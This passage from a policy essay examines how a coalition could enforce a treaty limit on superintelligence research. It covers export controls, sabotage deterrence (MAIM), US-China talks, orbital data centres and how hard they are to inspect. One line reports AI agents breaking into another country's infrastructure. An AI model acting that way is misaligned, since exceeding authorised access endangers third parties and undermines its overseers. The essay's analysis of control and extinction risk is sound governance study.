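Each departure also raises the cost of membership for the remaining countries, because they have to monitor the ones that left. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 190 countries, that monitoring each outsider costs one unit a year, and that members split the cost equally. With 150 members, each pays about 0.27 units. If 50 leave, each of the remaining 100 pays 0.9, more than three times as much. MIRI's team would have the large economies pay for the early monitoring, which would spare small countries most of this cost. The arrangement would then depend heavily on those few payers staying in.

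### What different outsiders depend on

Countries outside the agreement differ greatly in how much hardware they could use and how much help they would need to keep it running. The table uses the earlier rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for each H100.

| Outsider | H100 equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | What it needs from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, with its stock at the end of 2025 | 2 million | 21 minutes | The best chips, memory and chipmaking tools |
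| A Gulf company, with the chips licensed to it in 2025 | 90,000 | 8 hours | All its chips, spare parts and much of its expertise |
| A ship under a small state's flag | 1,000 | 29 days | Chips, fuel, a port and the flag itself |

If a major power such as China or the United States stayed out, the coalition would face an outsider that it could neither cut off from chips nor safely attack. China has the engineers and companies for frontier AI, makes some of its own chips and has nuclear weapons. The United States is even stronger in AI, and its companies design most of the world's AI chips. MIRI's team treats both countries as necessary members. At present the American president is among the most prominent opponents of strict limits, although people who discuss outsiders usually have a rogue state in mind. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*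 (2026) reports that Trump said at a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 that he opposed strong regulation of "SI" (short for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI in general) and would not allow it.

A country with money and cheap energy can host a great deal of computing power even if it cannot make the chips. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. One gigawatt is for Stargate UAE, which the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. At about one kilowatt per H100, the full campus could power five million H100s, nearly a quarter of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Newer chips would do more computing with the same electricity.

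The campus can grow only as fast as Washington licenses the chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each if they met strict security and reporting requirements. The Emirates had also promised to finance data centres at least as large in the United States and to align their security rules with American ones. These conditions are mainly meant to keep China from getting the chips or their computing power, and they do not stop an approved American company from using the campus for AI research.

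The UAE signed the leaders' call for control of frontier models, so it is not an obvious country to defy an agreement. But a host country depends most on its foreign suppliers before they deliver the hardware. If a government seized a finished campus and dismissed the foreign operators, it would have a frontier cluster for as long as its own engineers could keep it running.

A small state with neither money nor chips can sell legal shelter, either through its laws or by letting ships fly its flag. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a ship on the high seas is generally subject only to the jurisdiction of its flag state. A fixed platform offers less freedom within 200 nautical miles of shore, because the coastal state has jurisdiction over it there.

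Schemes to avoid regulation by running computers at sea have so far had little success. In 2023 Del Complex announced, as an art project, a floating cluster with more than 10,000 H100 chips that would escape regulation in international waters. A real company, HavenCo, began selling computer hosting in 2000 from Sealand, an old sea fort off the English coast whose owners claim independence. It found few customers and had closed by 2008.

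The main obstacles to running a data centre at sea would be refuelling and avoiding detection, not engineering. Microsoft ran 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, though they were connected to the shore by cable. A ship with 10,000 H100s would need about 10 megawatts, which is less than a large cruise ship can generate. But it would burn roughly 50 tonnes of fuel a day, so it would have to meet tankers regularly or come into port. Satellites could follow it wherever it went.

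The flag would offer little protection against a determined coalition. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which register a large share of the world's merchant ships, have agreed to procedures that let the United States board ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction. The United States may assume consent if the flag state does not answer within a few hours. Any navy may board a ship with no nationality. A small state would probably not accept sanctions to keep one customer's registration fee.

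### How far a coalition could withhold chips

Most advanced AI chips are designed in the United States. TSMC makes the processors in Taiwan with Dutch machines, then joins them to memory from South Korean or American companies. A government that controls any one of these steps can interrupt the supply. MIRI's team thinks that no other country could make state-of-the-art AI hardware if China, the United States and their close allies all joined the coalition.

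The treaty on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website would make this position a rule. Officials would, by default, refuse exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members. Members would also need permission to sell them any other chip made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, which includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. A country outside the agreement could therefore lose access to much more than AI, which most governments would find hard to accept.

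China shows what export controls can achieve against a strong country that tries to replace what it cannot buy. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced American chip that Chinese companies can get under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were building up their own chip industry, which he called "probably many years behind". Bessent was defending his government's policy, but production figures also suggest that China is behind. Nvidia sells millions of AI chips, whereas a US Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 that year.

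China's main obstacle to making advanced chips is its lack of extreme-ultraviolet machines, which the Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell there. Chinese factories use older machines and print the finest circuits in several passes, which is slower and spoils more chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine, but it had not yet produced a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

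Chinese AI models lag much less than Chinese chips do. Early in 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. Chinese developers can learn from published research, and they have had access to foreign chips that they bought before the rules tightened, rented abroad or obtained from smugglers. The November rule may widen the gap. It has slowed some Chinese models, according to News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). Alibaba says it is training the next version of its Qwen model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's.

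These export controls aim to keep China behind in a race, which is much easier than keeping it under the limit in the MIRI draft. On paper, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025 had about 80% of the performance of an H100. A year's output of 200,000 chips would therefore equal about 160,000 H100s, enough to complete a prohibited training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in just over four hours. No plausible tightening of export controls would bring China below that limit without its agreement.

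Withholding maintenance might achieve more than withholding new machines, because chip factories need a steady supply of spare parts and service. Congress has considered a bill that could require ASML and other foreign companies to stop supplying and servicing chipmaking equipment in China, according to UA.News' *US and EU to resume talks on China*. The Dutch foreign minister opposes the bill and insists that the Netherlands should decide its own export controls, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. Several governments could use their control over parts of the supply chain to block an outsider's progress, but they would have to agree to do so.

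MIRI's team expects an outsider with no chip factories to lose usable chips over time as they break and become obsolete. This would be slow. If 10% of its chips failed each year, a stock of 100,000 would fall to 59,000 after five years and 35,000 after ten, and would take more than 80 years to fall to 16. The outsider would also be looking for better training methods. If these reduced the compute it needed by more than 10% a year, it could do more each year with fewer chips. The slowest rate of progress in the earlier table was much faster than that, though it reflected the work of a whole field rather than one isolated country. MIRI's team accepts that such research could eventually cancel out the coalition's hardware advantage, but thinks a country with little compute would need many years.

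### From inducements to force

MIRI's team would prefer outsiders to join. Members would get access to the coalition's monitored computing clusters for useful applications, and poorer ones would receive technical help. Countries that stayed out would get no chips, and members would refuse to buy their AI services, so that a company could not profit from moving there. This would probably persuade most governments to join, because few have a frontier AI industry to protect, and most countries with many advanced chips depend on trade with the United States, China or both.

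Under the treaty proposed on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, the same enforcement rules would apply to members and non-members. If a country went ahead with dangerous research, the coalition would apply trade restrictions, freeze assets, ban travel and appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, the treaty allows "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by cyberattack, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. In an emergency, a state could skip the earlier steps.

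Any member could take such an action alone if it had "credible evidence" that someone was developing superintelligence or about to. It would have to limit harm to civilians, explain publicly what it was attacking and why, and stop once the threat had ended. A council of 15 states would judge the action only afterwards. This permits a quick response, but it also lets a government strike a competitor's data centre before the council has reviewed its evidence.

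Evidence of dangerous work in non-member countries would often be weak. Members would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but non-members would have no such duty. The coalition would depend on satellites, spies and informants, and the treaty only encourages members to help search for such work.

Members would also promise not to treat a properly limited Protective Action as aggression, but a country outside the treaty would not have made that promise and could regard the same strike as an act of war. The treaty cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and many lawyers would deny that it covers a strike on a laboratory whose work might become dangerous later.

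A member could leave with 12 months' notice. During that year, it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, and afterwards it would still face Protective Actions if it tried to build superintelligence. A government leaving in order to build superintelligence would have strong reason to refuse. The rule would be more useful as a warning, because the other members could infer from a refusal, months in advance, what the government probably intended.

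Threats of force are most believable against states that cannot hit back. The coalition could stop a ship or cut off a small state at little risk. A data center campus in the Gulf would be a large, fixed target, but attacking it could kill foreign staff and start a regional conflict. Sanctions on China or the United States would damage the world economy, and a strike on either could lead to nuclear war. Either could also veto any Security Council measure against itself.

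### Whether convinced governments would defect

Yudkowsky and Soares think force would rarely be necessary. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a government that understood the danger would not want to build superintelligence, because it would kill the government's own people and leaders too. Even North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law, has not used them against its enemies. They suggest that people who expect a country to defect are imagining leaders who see a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of extinction.

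A simple calculation shows how much depends on that belief. Let p be a leader's estimate of the chance that the project kills everyone, and let g be the value of success as a multiple of the loss from extinction. Compared with a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, the project looks worthwhile if

(1 − p) × g > p

If the chance of extinction is 5%, success needs to be only about a nineteenth as good as extinction would be bad for the gamble to be worthwhile. At 50% it must be equally good, and at 95% it must be 19 times as good. Very few leaders would take the gamble at 95%.

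But the calculation assumes that everyone else holds back. As in the stag hunt that Salib describes, a leader who expected a rival to go ahead anyway might prefer to be first, even with p at 95%. Fear would therefore keep governments in an agreement only if each could see that the others were complying.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a leader who remained unconvinced would probably not risk defying the ban if the United States, China, Russia and other powers made clear that they would treat any attempt as a threat to their own survival. They accept that enforcement may require war in the worst case, and they cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

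Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is persuasive about leaders who share their view of the risk, but few of the leaders who matter most seem to share it. Trump has called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need watching, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent considers the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves consider it an open question whether world leaders will come to share their view.

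### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* offers a way to restrain a major power that has not signed the agreement. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who is now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that a state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence has good reason to sabotage the project, because the rival may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the superintelligence, and everyone may die if it loses control.

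A state that felt threatened by a rival's AI project could begin with spying, then have insiders or hackers covertly sabotage training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data centres. A government that expected all this would have little to gain from a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think the major powers are already close to it. To make it more stable, they want governments to spell out how they would respond to a rival's project, build data centres far from cities and eventually accept inspections.

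Critics doubt that anyone could say where the threat begins, because AI takes over research gradually, whereas a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, has argued that recursive self-improvement is too late and too vague a trigger, and that states would have to draw the line much earlier. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja would draw it at the full automation of AI research. They reply that deterrence has always worked with some ambiguity, and that governments could make the line clearer by talking to each other. That answers part of the objection, but a rival that waited for full automation would not have acted on any of the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic.

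A state also has to detect a project before it can threaten it. Supporters reply that frontier AI currently needs enormous data centres and companies with thousands of employees, and that such companies leak information. This is a fair description of 2026, but it will become less accurate if automation lets small teams do the same work, and a breakthrough in methods may leave nothing for a satellite to see. Poor visibility could also lead a state to attack an ordinary commercial project by mistake.

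Escalation may be the most serious problem. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND have questioned whether the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds, and whether limited attacks could reliably stop a rival's AI programme. The developer may have copies of the model elsewhere and resume within weeks, so the attacker would have to strike again or harder. An attack on the territory of a nuclear power could lead to a much larger war. Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that frightened states will consider sabotage with or without a doctrine for it, and that it is safer if both sides know what to expect. They also think the milder methods would usually be enough.

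Sabotage may be better at discouraging projects than at stopping all of them. Suppose saboteurs have a 70% chance of finding and stopping any given project. Most governments would hesitate to spend billions on a project with a 30% chance of surviving. But if five projects went ahead, the chance of stopping all five would be only about 17%. This deterrence could support an agreement between major powers, particularly while AI research still needs large sites. On its own, it would leave each government to guess what the others could detect and would tolerate.

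### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, he and Trump agreed to hold another round and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising the next exchange "by November" and the Chinese government as promising it "in November".

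The governments have not said publicly what counts as an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash, and who would answer the calls. A working channel could still be useful if AI agents broke into another country's infrastructure, as OpenAI's have done, because their government would need a quick way to explain that it had not ordered an attack.

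Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they both wanted at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions. VOA reported that this agreement appeared in no written statement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. None of these understandings limits AI research.

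The separate AI dialogue was due eight days later, on 27 November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, said both governments had confirmed the date. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as planned for that month. As of early December, it is unconfirmed whether it took place.

Bessent had said beforehand that he expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". One reason is that export controls, the coalition's best means of pressure on most outsiders, divide the United States and China, which would have to lead it. A News reported that on 4 December the Chinese foreign ministry warned against using export controls to create a "technological iron curtain". Trump and Xi are due to meet again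 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

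## Computing in orbit and beyond

Even if every government signed an agreement, there would still be places that belong to no government. Herd's violator builds as far from Earth as necessary, which nobody can do yet. But companies have begun to put AI chips in orbit for ordinary commercial reasons. In the right orbit, solar panels get almost constant sunlight, and a satellite needs no land or connection to an overloaded power grid.

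### Hardware in orbit and hardware on paper

In November 2025 the American startup Starcloud launched a spacecraft with one H100 and used it to run a Google AI model, according to WXXI News' *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026). Google launched its own prototype on a SpaceX rocket on 1 October 2026. The satellite, which Google built with the satellite company Planet, is the size of a refrigerator and carries four TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs for its data centres, according to Beals (2026) in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*. Four weeks after the launch, it answered its first prompt. Beals (2026), in *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, called this the first AI response from a data-centre-class TPU in orbit.

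Neither Google's Suncatcher satellite nor Starcloud's satellite could do much to undermine a limit on AI research. Google's generates at most one kilowatt and can run only one of its four chips at a time, for about 20 minutes according to The Vanguard USA's *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit* (2026), or 15 minutes according to WXXI News. Starcloud's H100 would have to run continuously for more than nine months to reach 10²² FLOP, the lowest threshold in the MIRI draft.

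China has its own project, the Three-Body Computing Constellation. The research institute Zhejiang Lab and the company ADA Space launched its first 12 satellites in May 2025. By the developers' figures, the 12 can together perform about 5 quadrillion operations a second, which two or three H100s could match at low precision. The finished constellation would be 200 times as powerful, equivalent to about 500 H100s. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), a report from the University of Virginia, describes the constellation as part of China's military and intelligence strategy, so China would probably not welcome foreign inspectors.

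SpaceX has by far the largest plans. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorised it to deploy up to a million computing satellites, named Starmind, at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 kilometres. Each would have up to 250 kilowatts of power (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). At full power, a million satellites would have 250 gigawatts, enough to run about 250 million H100s, which is more than ten times the world's present stock.

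| Project | In orbit | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Starcloud | One H100 | Satellites that each run AI models independently |
| Google, Suncatcher | Four TPUs | Two linked satellites in 2027, later clusters of 81 |
| China, Three-Body | At least 12 satellites with modest processors | About 200 times the computing power of the first 12 |
| SpaceX, Starmind | None | Up to a million satellites by 2040 |
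| Blue Origin, Sunrise | None | Up to 51,600 satellites |

SpaceX has said it expects to begin deployment as early as 2028. Elon Musk, its chief executive, hopes to start in the third quarter of 2027, according to UA.News' *The Space Race for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). SpaceX will lose its FCC authorisation unless it has its first satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by November 2035 and the full million by November 2040, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026).

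SpaceX is more cautious when it addresses investors. In an April draft of its share filing, it warned that orbital computing rests on "unproven technologies", according to Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). In the public filing in May, it said that the timeline for launching 100 gigawatts of computing a year "may be difficult or impossible to determine", according to van Berkel's *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026). Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings do not show that SpaceX expects to fail.

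Google is both a rival and a partner of SpaceX. *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk* (Tokos, 2026) reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns a significant stake in SpaceX, and that the two companies were in talks in June about developing orbital data centres. Anthropic has also expressed interest, through its own partnership with SpaceX. If these plans succeed, some companies covered by a limit on recursive self-improvement could have part of their hardware in orbit within about a decade.

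### Doubts about cooling, cost and repair

A computer on the ground loses heat to air or water. A computer in orbit can only radiate its heat away, which takes a large surface. Tokos cites a calculation that one orbital data centre would need 2.15 million square feet of radiators, or about 0.2 square kilometres. Van Berkel is more optimistic about small satellites and thinks a design without pumps could plausibly remove 100 kilowatts of heat. Google calls cooling "a crucial research challenge", and its prototype has to switch off its chip after about 15 minutes.

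Slow connections between satellites may be a worse problem. Van Berkel compares a one-gigawatt data centre of 8,000 racks with 8,000 satellites that fly a few hundred metres apart and communicate by laser. On the ground, one half of the machine can send the other half 28,800 terabytes a second. With Starlink's current lasers, half of the satellites could send the other half about 2 terabytes a second if they fly in a flat sheet and 10 if they form a cube. Training a model with a trillion parameters would therefore take 100 to 1,000 times as long. Van Berkel calls his calculation crude and acknowledges that lasers a hundred times as fast, which Google envisions, would recover much of the lost speed. He still thinks it optimistic to expect competitive frontier training in orbit within ten years.

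NSDPI instead predicts that training will be among the first good uses of orbital data centres, because a training run can tolerate delays in contact with the ground. But that tolerance does not answer van Berkel's objection, which concerns traffic among the satellites.

Running a trained model is much easier than training one, since each satellite can do it alone. A constellation that could not train a frontier model could therefore still host thousands of copies of an AI researcher, which would send promising ideas to Earth for testing at scale.

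A single satellite may also be a substantial cluster. *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) reports that on 1 December Nvidia presented a rack of 72 Rubin chips that it had designed with SpaceX for Starmind. Even 72 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which the MIRI draft prohibits, in about 13 months without links to other satellites, and a Rubin chip is several times as fast as an H100.

NSDPI uses a model by Andrew McCalip to estimate that one gigawatt of capacity would cost $135.6 billion over five years in orbit and $16.6 billion on Earth, excluding chips. The orbital figure assumes launches cost $1,600 per kilogram. At $1 per kilogram, orbital capacity would still cost $58.9 billion because the satellites are expensive. It becomes slightly cheaper than capacity on the ground only if launches fall to $30 per kilogram and satellites also become lighter, cheaper and more reliable.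 *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) finds that such systems are technically feasible but would replace ordinary data centres only if mass, lifetime, communications and launch costs were all favourable.

According to Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space*, Google estimates that orbital clusters could make economic sense around 2035 if launch prices, now between $1,500 and $2,900 per kilogram, fall to about $200. Suncatcher's researchers think SpaceX would have to fly its new Starship rocket about 1,800 times to learn enough to cut prices that far. Musk is aiming for 30 Starship launches a day by 2030. SpaceX's record for one year is 165 orbital launches, all with its older Falcon 9.

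However, a violator would not need to compete on price. By NSDPI's figures, a satellite system with 1,000 H100s, which need about a megawatt, would weigh 27 tonnes. The launch would cost about $43 million, the satellite hardware $22 million and the chips $27 million to $40 million. Many governments could afford the total of roughly $100 million, although the same chips in a warehouse would be much cheaper and less conspicuous.

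Broken chips are hard to replace in orbit. McCalip's model assumes that 9% of chips fail each year, which would leave 62% after five years. The satellites last about five years before they burn up in the atmosphere. An orbital site that lost access to new launches would therefore disappear far sooner than the stranded chip stocks of a country outside an agreement.

### How visible an orbital site would be

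The heat that a radiator sheds depends on its area A, its temperature T in kelvins and its emissivity ε, which measures how well its surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator:

heat = ε × σ × A × T⁴, where σ = 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴

A flat radiator at 300 K, about room temperature, with an emissivity of 0.9 sheds about 410 watts per square metre from each side. With both sides free to radiate, it sheds about 830 watts per square metre, so a one-gigawatt site would need 1.2 square kilometres of radiator. Sunlight near Earth carries about 1,360 watts per square metre, so solar panels that convert 25% of it would have to cover another 3 square kilometres. The table applies the same figures to smaller sites, at one kilowatt per H100.

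| H100 equivalents | Power | Two-sided radiator | Solar panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kW | 19 m² | 47 m² |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1,200 m² | 2,900 m² |
| 1,000,000 | 1 GW | 1.2 km² | 2.9 km² |

These figures omit the heat that a radiator in low orbit absorbs from the Sun and from Earth, which emits about 240 watts per square metre, so the real area would be larger. They also omit the power for pumps, lasers and engines, the slow decay of the panels and any time in Earth's shadow. A hotter radiator, however, can be much smaller. At 370 K, the temperature for which Musk says AI chips are designed, the gigawatt site would need only about 0.5 square kilometres of radiator.

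The amount of heat a radiator sheds depends heavily on its temperature. Szondy reports that each Starmind satellite has 110 square metres of double-sided radiator. At 300 K this would shed 91 kilowatts, well short of the satellite's maximum of 250 kilowatts. To shed all 250, the radiator would have to run at about 386 K (113°C), which is hotter than the chips should be. SpaceX may plan to run the satellites below their maximum, or to pump the heat to a higher temperature, which takes extra power.

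*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a different design, with no separate radiator. The chips would be spread across the back of the solar array, which would also radiate their heat. The site would be smaller overall, but a gigawatt would still require an array of about 3 square kilometres.

No realistic design would hide an object of that size. The International Space Station has about 2,500 square metres of solar panels and is one of the brightest objects in the night sky. A gigawatt site would have more than a thousand times that panel area. It could be split into several thousand satellites, but radar can track objects in low orbit only about ten centimetres across. Warm satellites also emit infrared light, which van Berkel calls a major headache for astronomers. A Dutch-led radio telescope has picked up unintended radio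 noise from individual Starlink satellites.

It is much harder to tell what a satellite does. A cluster of 16 H100s would need about half the solar panel area of a current Starlink satellite. From the ground, a satellite carrying one could pass for an ordinary communications satellite, which also turns most of its electricity into heat. More than 11,000 Starlink satellites are already in orbit, and counting them would not reveal whether a few dozen contained AI chips.

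### Inspecting and disabling satellites

Every AI satellite needs a rocket to reach orbit, and few organisations can supply one. SpaceX launched Google's prototype, and it also launches satellites for OneWeb and Amazon Leo, the main competitors of its own Starlink network. Only about a dozen countries have ever launched a satellite with their own rocket, and some of these can lift no more than a few hundred kilograms. At NSDPI's mass per watt, even the 16-chip cluster would weigh about 430 kilograms. The chips also come from the same few factories as chips used on the ground, so a coalition that registered every new chip would notice if a large number went to a satellite maker.

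The best time to inspect a satellite is therefore before launch. Inspectors could open it, count the chips and seal a monitoring device to them, perhaps one of the network recorders that Harack and colleagues describe. The device might be safer in orbit than in a data centre, because the owner could not physically reach it without a repair mission that everyone would see, though the owner could still attack it through software.

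Once a satellite is in orbit, inspectors cannot visit it, and its operator can upload new programs at any time. Inspectors could count its 72 chips before launch, but that would not show whether the chips would later process images or do AI research. Without a monitoring device, a coalition would depend on the operator's records and staff on the ground.

A coalition that found a violation would have trouble ending it by force. NSDPI points out that no single strike could disable a constellation, because the remaining satellites would keep working. Each strike would also create debris. A 2021 test in which Russia destroyed one of its own satellites left more than 1,500 trackable pieces and forced the crew of the International Space Station to take shelter. Van Berkel warns that debris from one damaged satellite could set off a cascade of failures among its neighbours. At the top of Starmind's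 altitude range, around 1,000 kilometres, fragments can stay in orbit for centuries, so an attack on thousands of satellites could make those orbits unusable for everyone, including the attacker.

A coalition would try milder measures first, such as seizing the ground stations, arresting the operators, hacking the satellites or jamming their signals. Jamming would have to be nearly perfect, because a laser link of 100 gigabits a second could transmit a trillion-parameter model, which takes up about a terabyte, in 80 seconds. Refusing further launches would be safer and would eventually work, but could take five years. A major power with its own rockets could ignore the refusal, just as it could ignore export controls on chips.

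### Whether space is a legal vacuum

In *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (JURIST, 2026), Vishal Sharma argues that orbital computers will be "Legal Ghost Ships" that no court or regulator can reach. Several articles of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 are relevant to this claim, and more than a hundred states, including every major space power, have joined the treaty.

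Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state that has a space object on its registry keeps jurisdiction and control over it, much as a flag state does over a ship. Article VI makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to subject it to "authorization and continuing supervision". Space probably looks lawless because Article II forbids states to claim sovereignty over any part of it, including the Moon, and on Earth most law follows territory.

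Article VI assigns this supervision to "the appropriate State Party", which lawyers usually take to include the operator's home country. Sharma is mistaken in saying that it names the launching state. Under either description, the United States must supervise Starmind, and SpaceX had to ask the FCC for permission. The FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan for altitudes below 600 kilometres and requires another before the company may use higher ones. An American court can't physically reach a satellite in orbit, but it can fine the company or order its staff to switch the satellite off.

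A satellite is therefore under the law of one country, and other countries have no right to inspect it or to demand that its owner follow their rules. Sharma is more convincing on this problem. He proposes that international law require tamper-resistant software in the hardware itself to prove compliance, which is close to what specialists propose for data centres on the ground. The treaty also requires governments to supervise without specifying what they must supervise for. It does not mention AI, and a government that allowed unrestricted AI research at home could allow it in orbit too.

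A company might therefore look for a lenient state of registry, but this is harder for a satellite than for a ship. Under the Registration Convention of 1975, only a "launching State" may register a space object. A state qualifies if it launches the object, pays for the launch, or provides the territory or launch site. If a company from a small, permissive country bought a launch from Florida, the United States would also be a launching state. The two governments would have to agree which of them would register the satellite, and both would be liable for damage. The US government could also refuse to license the launch.

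The American startup Swarm Technologies has already evaded this kind of control. In 2017 the FCC refused to authorise four tiny Swarm satellites because it feared that nobody could track them. Swarm launched them on an Indian rocket anyway in January 2018. The FCC found out and Swarm paid $900,000 to settle the case, but the satellites stayed in orbit. Governments could close this gap if every launching country refused to launch a foreign satellite without proof that its home country had approved it.

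Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty already requires states to authorise private activity in space, so a coalition's members would need no new power over satellites and could make compliance with an AI limit a condition of every licence. They would still need a new agreement to let each other's inspectors see the satellites before launch.

Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to let representatives of other parties visit their stations, installations, equipment and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies, provided the other parties allow the same and the visitors give reasonable notice. Almost nobody can get there to use this right. Satellites in orbit are not on a celestial body, so the article gives no right to inspect the computing facilities that companies are about to build there.

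### Industry that no longer needs Earth

All these controls work because the hardware comes from Earth. They would fail against an industry on the Moon or an asteroid that made its own chips and power. Nobody has built even a small factory there, so what follows is speculation. It would take at least these steps:

| Step | Whether observers could see it |
|---|---|
| Launch the first machines | Yes, missile-warning satellites detect rocket launches |
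| Land and set up a power supply | Yes from lunar orbit, and from Earth if the site is very large |
| Dig up and refine raw materials | Yes from lunar orbit, but hardly from Earth |
| Make chips | No, the work could take place indoors or underground |
| Build more machines and factories | Only as the site spreads |
| Run AI systems | As heat, if the site is large or the telescope close |
| Send the results home | Rarely, since a laser beam is narrow |

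The best-known plan for the early steps is *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2013), by Philip Metzger, then at NASA, and colleagues. They calculated that as little as 12 tonnes of equipment, landed on the Moon over about 20 years, could grow into an industry that supplied itself. People on Earth would operate the first machines remotely. Each generation of machines would then make more of the next one's parts, until the industry could spread to the asteroids by itself. Metzger and his colleagues call their modelling simple, and no one has tested the plan in practice.

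Their plan reasonably leaves chips until last. A single extreme-ultraviolet machine from ASML weighs around 180 tonnes, fifteen times the plan's minimum shipment, and contains more than 100,000 parts from a worldwide network of suppliers. Chip factories also use large amounts of carbon and hydrogen compounds, and both elements are scarce in most lunar soil. A site might manage with older, simpler chips, but it would need more of them and more power. As long as the site imported its chips, the coalition could cut off the supply.

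A violator would also need very capable AI and robots to build such an industry secretly or quickly. A project that already had them would probably have broken the limit on Earth, where inspectors could have found it. It is more plausible that a project would take refuge at a distant site after succeeding, or that a lawful mining business there would later change its purpose, than that a violator would start there.

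Computing sites are easier to hide far from Earth. A dark asteroid one kilometre across, as far from the Sun as Earth is, absorbs about a gigawatt of sunlight and gives it off as heat. A 100-megawatt computing site on its surface, enough for 100,000 H100s, would need about 0.3 square kilometres of solar panels. The panels would use sunlight that the asteroid would have absorbed anyway, so the asteroid's total heat output would hardly change. A spacecraft passing close by could detect the panels, but an infrared telescope near Earth might not detect anything unusual.

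Even if someone noticed, any response would be slow. A signal reaches the Moon in 1.3 seconds, and a spacecraft gets there in about three days. NASA's OSIRIS-REx probe took just over two years to reach the near-Earth asteroid Bennu. NASA's Psyche probe, launched in 2023, needs about six years to reach an asteroid in the main belt. If a hostile site doubled its machinery every year, a rate invented for illustration, and a mission left on the day of discovery, the site would be four times as large after a two-year journey and 64 times as large after a six-year one. Whether a regime could accept such delays depends on how soon a violator's lead would become decisive.

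### Races for resources and the case against expansion

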